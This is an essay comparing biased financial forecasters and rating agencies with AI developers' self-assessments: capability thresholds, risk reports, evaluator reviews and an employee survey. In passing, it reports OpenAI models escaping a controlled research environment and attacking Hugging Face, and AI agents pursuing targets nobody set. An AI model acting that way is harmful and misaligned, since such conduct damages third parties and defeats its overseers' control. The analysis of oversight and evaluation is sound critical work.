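# Which lessons of conflicted financial forecasters apply to AI developers' claims about their own systems

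## The claims and the conflicts being compared

A conflicted forecaster publishes a prediction or assessment while standing to gain from a particular answer. Economists have studied two such groups for decades, stock analysts at investment banks and the agencies that grade bonds for the organisations selling them. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as developers, now publish comparable claims. They report their models' test scores, forecast what the next models will do, and estimate how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe. They have a stake in what readers conclude because they also sell those models, raise money on their promise and deal with governments that might restrict them.

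### Analysts, rating agencies and who pays them

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and follows listed companies, usually in one industry. The analyst talks to managers, suppliers and customers, then publishes forecasts of each company's earnings and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell its shares. Investors mostly pay for this research through commissions on their trades.

Banks often earn fees from the companies their analysts cover, for instance by underwriting a share offering, which means selling a company's new shares to investors. An analyst whose employer has such a relationship with a company is called an affiliated analyst. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how these fees affected analysts' pay. Their pay depended partly on their outside reputation, especially their standing in an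 annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. It also depended on their contribution to revenue, which was most measurable when they helped with underwriting deals. Analysts who helped could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992 that an internal Morgan Stanley memo described the bank's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

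Credit rating agencies grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The grade, from AAA down to D on the best-known scale, is the agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings by subscription, but since the 1970s the bond's seller has usually paid the agency, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The seller wants a high grade because it lowers the interest that investors demand, and a seller who dislikes the grade can take the next bond to a competitor. The seller can also sound out several agencies and buy only the most favourable opinion, which critics call ratings shopping. An analyst has a conflict over only some companies, whereas under issuer-pays an agency has one over nearly every rating it sells, so researchers have few unconflicted ratings for comparison.

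A conflict gives a reason to expect bias, which differs from simply being wrong. Take a forecaster's error on case *i*, the forecast minus the outcome, and split it in two:

error*ᵢ* = *b* + *eᵢ*

The term *eᵢ* is random error, which averages zero over many cases, and *b* is bias, the average error. The average squared error is *b*² + *σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the random error. Suppose one analyst overstates every company's growth by 3 points, while another is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. Only the first is biased, but her average squared error is 9 and his is 100, so she is the better guide. A reader who knows her bias can also correct for it by subtracting 3.

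Finding *b* requires ground truth, meaning the later outcome that the forecast is scored against. Where outcomes are slow or noisy, researchers instead compare affiliated analysts with analysts who don't have the conflict. This measures only how much further the affiliated analysts lean than the others, who may lean too.

### Two studies of affiliated analysts

Michaely and Womack collected the recommendations that analysts issued on 391 American companies in the year after they first sold shares to the public, in 1990 or 1991. Only 3 of the 360 recommendations were "sell", so optimism was not limited to analysts at the lead underwriters. The researchers compared 112 buy recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts with 102 from analysts at other firms. They measured each stock's return minus that of companies of similar size.

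In the three days around the announcement, the underwriters' picks rose 2.7% and the others' picks 4.4%. Investors apparently discounted the underwriters' advice, though the difference was only marginally significant. They did not discount it enough, since over the following year the underwriters' picks trailed similar-sized companies by 5.3%, while the others' picks beat similar-sized companies by 13.1%. Allowing for company size, industry and timing reduced this gap from 18.4 percentage points to 15.5.

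In the 30 trading days before a buy recommendation, stocks recommended by their own underwriters had fallen 1.6%, while those recommended by other brokerages had risen 4.1%. This is what one would expect if banks were trying to support clients whose share prices were falling. Weak analysis at particular banks does not explain why the underwriters' picks did worse, because at 12 of 14 brokerages, buy recommendations on other banks' offerings did better than those on the brokerage's own.

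Motive is harder to establish. A company may hire the bank that honestly thinks most highly of it. An analyst who has spent months preparing an offering may also focus on the company's particulars and neglect how similar companies usually fare. Michaely and Womack thought deliberate favouritism was the likelier cause, partly because 23 of the 26 finance professionals they polled chose it over honest selection. Those 23 included ten of the 13 investment bankers polled, who answered against their own interest. But a poll of 26 people is weak evidence of analysts' motives.

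Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied already public companies that were selling more shares. They began with 2,400 such offerings from 1989 to 1994. For each affiliated forecast or recommendation before an offering, they looked for one on the same company from an analyst whose bank had not underwritten its shares. The two had to be issued within 60 days of each other, or within a year for growth forecasts.

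| Average before the offering | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as % of share price | 7.04 | 7.09 | 775 |
| Next year's earnings, as % of share price | 9.88 | 9.80 | 745 |
| Five-year earnings growth rate, % | 21.29 | 20.73 | 467 |
| Recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 | 436 |

The lead underwriters' analysts did not forecast significantly higher earnings than unaffiliated analysts. Their growth forecasts were slightly higher, and the difference was clearly significant in the median but only marginally so in the mean. Their recommendations were much more favourable: 0.7% were "sell" or "strong sell", against 5.8% for unaffiliated analysts. Lin and McNichols pointed out that the two groups differed most on the claims that are hardest to check. A company reports its earnings every year,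 but a growth forecast covers five years, and a recommendation often has no stated horizon. They also allowed for an innocent explanation, that companies pick underwriters whose analysts agree with everyone else about next year but are more optimistic about the long run.

Investors seem to have read a "hold" from a lead underwriter's analyst as something closer to "sell". Over three days, the stock did 2.2 percentage points worse than after a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst. For returns after those three days, however, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference between affiliated and unaffiliated recommendations of the same grade. They suggested that affiliated analysts may know more about the company, and that this offsets the error from bias.

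The two studies disagree about later returns partly because they measured different things. Lin and McNichols compared ratings on a common set of companies and counted returns only while a recommendation was in force. They acknowledged that this design largely removes the effect of which companies an analyst chooses to promote. That choice may explain much of Michaely and Womack's result. Investors also have less independent information about newly public companies than about established ones. Both estimates are imprecise. The test statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 3 to 34 percentage points for Michaely and Womack's one-year gap. Lin and McNichols' figures imply that, in the first year after an offering, affiliated strong buys did anywhere from about 4 points worse to 3 points better than unaffiliated ones, and they warned that their method probably understates the uncertainty. Both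 ranges are consistent with a small cost to investors. The pattern across kinds of statement is a firmer basis for comparison with AI because it does not depend on noisy stock returns.

### What AI developers publish

Developers' claims fall into four kinds, and they differ a great deal in how soon anyone could prove them wrong.

Test scores are the most concrete of the developers' claims. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives results from a test of how well a model can substitute for researchers at the American developer Anthropic. An unreleased model that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for its earlier Mythos 5. Anyone with the model and the test could repeat the measurement, but the public has no access to the model. The score alone is weak evidence of what the model would do outside the test.

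Forecasts of future capability are often much looser. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June 9 announcement of a new model, Anthropic wrote of "more capable models arriving in the coming months". The company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, so the forecast came true. But it had given no measure of capability and no date, and Anthropic decides when its models come out. Some forecasts concern how a model will behave. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains the test results and safety findings OpenAI published with the model, has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. These forecasts come from simulating the model's use on the company's internal coding work, and OpenAI could score them against its own later records.

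A third kind of claim states whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or reassess risk. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, OpenAI judged that two models, Astra and Sol, met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra also met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol did not. Such claims depend on scores and on judgement about what the scores mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, defines two weapons thresholds in terms that require considerable judgement. A model reaches the lower one if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological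 weapon, and the higher one if it could functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty".

The fourth kind of claim is an estimate of catastrophic risk, published in a risk report where a developer makes its case for how likely its models are to cause severe harm with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February graded four dangers in words. It rated the risk of a model sabotaging an organisation that relies on it "very low but not negligible", and the risk of AI helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. By August Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

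The August grade rests on a chain of eight main claims, listed in the contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can dispute each claim, but no annual accounts will settle the matter. The claims are estimates of tail risk, the risk of a rare event with very large losses, and an uneventful year is almost as likely when that risk is low as when it is very low.

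If the pattern Lin and McNichols found among stock analysts also holds for AI developers, a developer's stake should distort test scores least, and threshold judgements and risk estimates most. This inference calls for caution because the evidence comes from analysts, not developers.

### Judging one's own product

An AI developer judges its own product, unlike analysts and rating agencies. In this respect, it is more like the company whose shares an analyst covers than like a conflicted third party, and some of its claims have closer parallels elsewhere in finance.

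Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own future earnings. Managers know more than any analyst about the company's orders, and a share price or a bonus may depend on what they say. They can also influence the outcome by bringing forward a sale or putting off an expense to meet a number they have announced. An AI developer that forecasts its next model's abilities is in much the same position. The main difference is that guidance normally gives a quantity and a period, so anyone can check it within months.

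For risk estimates, the closer parallel is a bank's internal risk model, a statistical system the bank uses to estimate how much it could lose on its loans and trades. Regulators have allowed large banks to use these estimates in calculating how much capital they must hold against losses, so a lower estimate means a lower requirement. Because this tempts banks to underestimate, researchers have compared their estimates with later outcomes. Threshold claims are similar, since a developer that finds its AI model below a threshold avoids the safeguards, cost or delay that crossing it would bring.

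Some explanations of underwriters' bias don't carry over to a developer assessing its own system. A company can choose the underwriter that thinks best of it, but this form of selection applies to a developer only when it hires someone else to check its claims. Direct incentive still applies, as does the inside view, which is probably stronger because the people who judge a model work alongside those who built it and may have joined the company because they believed in its approach.

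AI developers' claims also largely lack a comparison group. Lin and McNichols could pair each affiliated analyst with an unaffiliated one who covered the same company under similar rules. The nearest equivalent for a developer is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its risk claims, but the match is poor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument on behalf of the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

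Despite all this, the self-assessor's knowledge is the best reason not to discard its claims. Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, among its protections against weapons misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that in August the company itself, despite its conflict of interest, disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors and downgraded its February verdict.

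## Which way the bias points, and for which audience

To correct a biased claim, a reader has to know which way it leans before asking how far. Suppose a developer's estimate is wrong by an amount *m*. The reader knows *m*, and believes with probability *p* that the estimate is too high rather than too low. Subtracting *m* removes the error if the reader has the direction right, but doubles it to 2*m* otherwise. The expected squared error after the correction is

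(1 − *p*) × (2*m*)² = 4(1 − *p*)*m*²

If a bias has size *m* and a reader is right about its direction with probability *p*, leaving the estimate alone gives an expected squared error of *m*². Correcting by the full *m* gives 4(1 − *p*)*m*², which is smaller only if *p* is above 0.75. The correction that minimizes this error is (2*p* − 1)*m*, which is 80% of *m* for a reader who is 90% sure of the direction and zero for one who thinks both directions equally likely, however large the bias.

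Analysts' stock recommendations are almost certainly biased upward, since analysts rarely tell anyone to sell. But the same analysts' earnings forecasts can be biased downward.

### What analysts tell small and large investors

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, asked whether affiliated analysts believe their own favourable recommendations. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company and one who exaggerates for gain may both publish "buy", so recommendations alone cannot separate them. Earnings forecasts can help, because the sincere analyst should be too optimistic in both recommendations and forecasts, while the other will exaggerate only where it benefits them.

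A revised version with the same title (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) covered 2,484 companies from February 1994 to December 2002. Affiliated analysts gave more favourable recommendations than unaffiliated ones but forecast lower earnings, both in absolute terms and relative to the consensus (the average of analysts' current forecasts). Lin and McNichols had found no difference in earnings forecasts, but they looked at forecasts made close to a share offering, while the later study followed companies for longer afterwards.

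Malmendier and Shanthikumar used New York Stock Exchange records to compare how investors respond to analysts, treating small trades as those of individuals and large trades as those of institutions. Small traders took recommendations literally. They bought on "buy", held on "hold", and made no distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Large traders discounted the advice, reacting weakly or not at all to positive recommendations and selling on neutral ones. When analysts revised their earnings forecasts, large traders bought after upward revisions and sold after downward ones, while small traders tended to buy after either.

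Affiliated analysts therefore gain from inflating a recommendation, because it draws in small investors and pleases the company's managers. They lose little with institutions, which recognise the bias. An inflated earnings forecast does not bring these benefits. Managers prefer a low forecast shortly before they announce results, because they can beat it. Affiliated analysts were more likely than others to issue a last forecast before the announcement that was too low, which also helped the company.

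The third step compared each analyst's recommendation for a stock with their forecast for it. Among affiliated analysts, those with the most inflated recommendations had the most pessimistic forecasts, a statistically significant relationship. Among unaffiliated analysts, the relationship was slightly positive and not significant. Honest over-optimism cannot easily produce the negative relationship. A positive one would not have proved honesty, however, because an analyst's real beliefs can mask some deliberate distortion.

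Malmendier and Shanthikumar also scored individual analysts on the gap between their two kinds of statement. Depending on the measure, between 44% and 76% of even the unaffiliated analysts showed strong strategic distortion, so the share is a rough guide at best. The more useful finding is that analysts with a large gap in one period tended to have one later, so a reader could learn whom to discount.

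The 2007 version reports that affiliated analysts waited 43 days longer than others before changing a recommendation, and were quicker to upgrade than to downgrade. They updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same pace as everyone else, so slow access to news does not explain the pattern. Competition did not reduce their optimism, since they were more positive about stocks that more analysts covered.

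Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts did not differ significantly in their long-term growth forecasts, even though these should be easy to inflate because they are so hard to check. Neither group of traders paid attention to affiliated analysts' growth forecasts, so perhaps the analysts had little to gain from inflating them. This qualifies the idea that bias grows as claims become harder to check. Bias also seems to depend on whether an audience will act on the claim.

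### What a developer wants each audience to believe

An AI developer has more audiences than an analyst, and its incentives with each can be worked out in the same way.

Investors pay more for shares in companies they expect to grow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was citing a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to list its shares. A company in that position gains if investors overestimate what its next models will do and underestimate the chance of an accident that halts sales. Legal liability for misleading investors gives the company a reason not to encourage either error.

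Business customers want a capable model that won't embarrass them. A developer has reason to exaggerate both qualities, though customers discover ordinary failures when they use the model. Safety can be a selling point. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had helped it win large business customers.

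Recruits respond to some of the same claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many of the thousands of candidates the company had recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Researchers who worry about AI are drawn to an employer that takes a grave danger seriously and handles it well. That gives a developer a reason to play up the danger of AI in general and play down the danger of its own systems.

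The direction of a developer's bias when it addresses regulators depends on what they are deciding. If they might hold back one model, its developer wants the risk to look small. If they are writing rules for a whole industry, a developer that already meets the likely requirements may gain from making the risk look large, because the rules would cost its competitors more. Competitors also read what a developer publishes, so it may hide how fast its research is going to avoid revealing what works, or boast about it to discourage them.

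| Audience | Claim | Expected bias | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Future capability and revenue | Too high | Legal liability |
| Investors | Chance of a costly accident | Too low | Legal liability |
| Business customers | What the model can do, and how reliably | Too high | Customers' own experience |
| Recruits | Danger of AI in general | Too high | Fear may put some people off the field |
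| Recruits | Quality of the developer's own safeguards | Too high | Staff talk to candidates |
| Regulators judging one model | Danger of that model | Too low | Loss of trust if an accident follows |
| Regulators writing rules for everyone | Danger of AI in general | Unclear | The rules bind the developer too |
| Rivals | Pace of research | Unclear | Secrecy and boasting point in opposite directions |

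These directions are inferred from incentives, and nobody has measured them the way Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured analysts' bias. Developers also find it harder to give different audiences different messages, because a risk report goes to investors, regulators and rivals on the same day. Analysts could be candid with institutions in their earnings forecasts and flatter the company in their recommendations, because small investors ignored the content of the forecasts.

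One pair of documents suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on whether a document is about the developer's own systems or about rules for everyone. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the evaluator METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August, which covered the danger of the company's own systems, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Yet in September Amodei published an essay that argued for rules on everyone and gave AI's sudden acceleration as a main reason for slowing down.

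This comparison is much weaker evidence than a correlation across thousands of forecasts. The essay came later, when the company may have known more, and the redactions in Anthropic's published report may have been meant to keep research secret from competitors. Still, readers can repeat the comparison whenever a developer describes the same fact to two audiences, for instance in a share prospectus and a risk report.

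### Are the warnings advertising?

The direction of the bias is least certain in developers' most dramatic claim, that AI could cause a catastrophe. Calling a system dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) used the critics' term for such warnings, "doom marketing".

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this case mainly from Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which set out five kinds of catastrophic risk. The article calls the essay a "pitch deck" as well as a warning. Readers who accept that AI is the most consequential technology in history have a reason to invest in it, and if they also accept that Anthropic is the responsible developer, they have a reason to choose Anthropic. The company raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared.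 The article also argues that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and more research, were too modest for someone who really expected systems capable of destabilising civilisation within a year or two.

Critics made a similar point about timing in June, when Anthropic said it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development (quoted in Semafor). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing only days before. But the timing proves little. Anthropic issues warnings often, and between February and early June it raised money twice and filed to go public, so many of the warnings were bound to come close to a deal.

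David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture" by frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei replied that the company tries to design proposals that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. He noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions answer the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but the rules could still give it an advantage over rivals of its own size.

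One reply to the marketing theory is that warnings harm the speaker's own interests. Gavin Baker, an investor and critic of Amodei, gave evidence for this in August when he complained that Amodei's statements had helped turn the public against AI and increased opposition to new data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as anyone. Baker's complaint and Sacks's can both be true if the warnings hurt the industry but help Anthropic within it. Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's hostility and blamed a wider loss of trust. If he is right, his warnings harm his interests less than Baker thinks, which makes them weaker evidence of his sincerity.

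The other reply is that outsiders have confirmed some of what developers warned about. METR's finding supports the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, though METR cautioned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards. Such confirmation makes the speaker's motives less important, because a sales pitch can also be true. But it covers only the speed of progress and the fact that models have misbehaved, so forecasts of catastrophe still need a scored record of their own.

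### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of AI agents could pursue targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

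Amodei's plan had three parts. Developers would give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, called this a change of position because Amodei had thought in January that autocracies would carry on regardless, making a slowdown essentially impossible. Puel also judged the unilateral measures modest.

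Amodei's interests differ from claim to claim in the essay. The statement that AI is accelerating would please most people thinking of buying Anthropic's shares. His admission that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic is harder to explain as promotion. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so on his own account this part of the plan did not require Anthropic to give up its position. A limit on everyone may even protect whichever company is ahead, which Karpf thought was Anthropic.

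Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere, but objected that all the proposals benefited Anthropic and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did delay its own listing that year, citing its safety work. That looks like the sacrifice Karpf was asking for, but OpenAI had fallen behind its main rival and might have had other reasons to wait. The article also quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

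Others thought no slowdown was needed. Trump rejected the idea within two days (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), which suggests that the call did the CEOs some political harm. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani 2026), Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, says market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred each company to handle its own safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei. All of these people have a stake in the outcome. Huang would sell fewer chips if developers built more slowly, and Anthropic's competitors might welcome limits on a company that was pulling ahead of them.

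Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized Amodei for not being cautious enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop.

In late November, Amodei put numbers on part of his proposal. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the new model's first 14 days, Gangwar reported. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety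 work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised his metaphor to say that the car was slowing to 85.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise could have had many causes. Investors may have expected fewer accidents or friendlier regulators, or taken the delay as a sign of how strong the next model would be. Whatever the reason, an outsider can no longer assume that the delay cost Anthropic's owners anything, even though rivals kept working, so it can't simply be treated as a sacrifice that shows the company means what it says.

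### When a statement against interest deserves more weight

People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it, and the logic is sound. What matters is how much likelier the statement is if it is true than if it is false. Take a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and suppose a developer would warn about a serious danger 60% of the time. If false warnings only do harm to the developer, it might issue one 5% of the time when the danger is not serious. A warning then raises the reader's estimate to 75%:

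(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

Now suppose that warnings also attract investors and recruits, so the developer would issue one 40% of the time even when there was no serious danger. The same warning then raises the estimate only to 27%. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on how often the developer would raise the alarm anyway, which outsiders can't observe. The warning could still be true, but the reader's estimate stays close to the original 20%.

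The test can also mislead a reader who misjudges the speaker's interest. An affiliated analyst may forecast low earnings for a client of the bank so that the client can beat the forecast. A reader who thinks the low forecast goes against the bank's interest might trust it for that reason.

To earn extra weight, a developer's statement should damage the developer's standing with the audiences it depends on and bring no obvious gain with any other audience. Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors comes close to meeting this standard. It revealed to customers and regulators that a safeguard had failed, and it did nothing to make the models look more capable. A warning that AI in general may be catastrophic is different, because it can raise the speaker's standing with investors and recruits even as it alarms everyone else.

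A reader therefore learns more by breaking a warning into parts than by judging whether the speaker is sincere. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Developers usually gain by overstating capability and nearly always gain by overstating safeguards, so a reader can discount claims about each with some confidence about the direction of the bias. The two biases have opposite effects on the estimate of overall danger, because overstating capability raises it and overstating safeguards lowers it. Unless the reader knows which effect is larger, the developer's motives are not a good reason to adjust its overall estimate in either direction.

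## How judgement near a threshold favours the claimant

A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold must turn an uncertain estimate into a yes or no. A yes works against the developer's interests, so its incentive is clearer here than in most of its claims. Near the threshold, a small judgement call can change the answer without anyone reporting a false number.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 60 or more on a test, and a reviewer may move the score by up to 5 points to allow for things the test misses. If 100 models have scores spread evenly from 50 to 70, about 50 of them need safeguards when the reviewer makes no adjustments. That number hardly changes if upward and downward adjustments balance. But if the reviewer always finds a reason to subtract 5, only the 25 models that originally scored 65 or more need safeguards.

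Each of those decisions might look reasonable by itself. An outsider can see the bias only by comparing many scores before and after adjustment, and needs later outcomes to tell whether the adjustments were wrong. Researchers have had all of this information for one important group of credit ratings.

### What a rating agency added to its own model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds financed by selling notes in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

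The agency's model simulated how much of a pool might default. It then found a loss rate so high that the pool would exceed it only very rarely. For a AAA rating over seven years, for example, the agency Fitch set the acceptable chance at 0.08%. If that loss rate was 30%, the lower tranches could absorb 30% of losses and the model allowed the other 70% of the CDO to be AAA:

AAA share allowed = 1 − loss rate in the AAA scenario

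A committee made the final decision and could depart from the model. An earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), compares the share the model allowed with the share the agency granted.

| CDOs | AAA share the model allowed | Adjustment, in percentage points | AAA share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 | 75.5% |
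| Fifth with the highest model share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agency raised the AAA share in 84% of cases. The increases were largest where its model allowed the smallest AAA share, so CDOs with very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. This suited the banks that arranged the deals, which typically could not sell the notes without a particular rating. The banks could run the agency's software in advance to see what it would allow, and a bank that could not agree with the agency could pay a small fee and try another agency.

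The table does not prove favouritism. If the model made random errors and the committee corrected them, the committee would also add most to the CDOs that the model had rated too harshly. Griffin and Tang therefore checked the reasons agencies gave for departing from their models, which included an experienced manager, insurance on the notes, access to emergency cash and extra collateral. The first three together explained less than 1% of the variation in adjustments once the researchers had allowed for the model's result and the collateral. Extra collateral explained more, but CDOs that had it received smaller adjustments, although the agencies' stated reason implies they should have received larger ones.

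The committee might instead have relied on a separate simulation of the cash reaching each tranche. If so, CDOs that did well in that simulation relative to the main model should have received larger adjustments. Among the 408 CDOs with the necessary data, those that did well by this measure received smaller ones.

The most telling evidence is that the agency later downgraded the notes with large adjustments more severely than the others. If the committee had known something that the model missed, those notes should have held up just as well. The difference remained after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO, its year of issue and the features above. Their estimates imply that each extra 10 percentage points of AAA raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about a fifth.

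The agency also relaxed the standard itself. Griffin and Tang found that 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA before April 2007 met only its published standard for AA, the next grade down. The looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, a small change that could still decide the rating of a CDO built to qualify narrowly. From about April 1, 2007, most new CDOs met the published AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser one for CDOs it had already rated. Given both the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only the protection required for a BBB rating.

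The data come from one large, unnamed agency, and the later downgrades mostly reflect a single financial crisis. Griffin and Tang could not rule out that an unknown factor explained the adjustments, and they did not show that anyone meant to mislead investors. They noted that regulators had examined more than two million emails and found little evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing messages. Any evidence of intent is much weaker than their evidence that the agency's judgement favoured its clients and that its model would have served investors better.

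### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic faced a comparable decision in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The fear is that an AI that can do AI research would improve itself faster than people could manage. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for this work, so the tests could no longer show how close Opus 4.6 was to a dangerous level.

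Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

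Five of the 16 employees had initially given a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful of the model on reflection. That may be true, but the employees who gave reassuring answers could have misread the question too, and Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers. A check that looks for mistakes on only one side will move the result towards the other, even if everyone involved is honest. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

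One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative one in its report. METR thought it would be fair to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and to add that the survey had assumed only "modest" software improvements.

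A larger problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance of a dangerous capability would choose the same answer as one who saw almost none. Even if every employee had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. Employees also read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

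METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, because AI could speed up research dangerously even if people still directed the research.

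Later downgrades of CDOs suggested that the rating agency's adjustments had been wrong, whereas METR's agreement suggests that Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.6 was right, even though the evidence for it was poor. Anthropic's survey shows how a developer's preferred answer can enter an assessment, but does not show that it changed the verdict.

### Just under a factor of two

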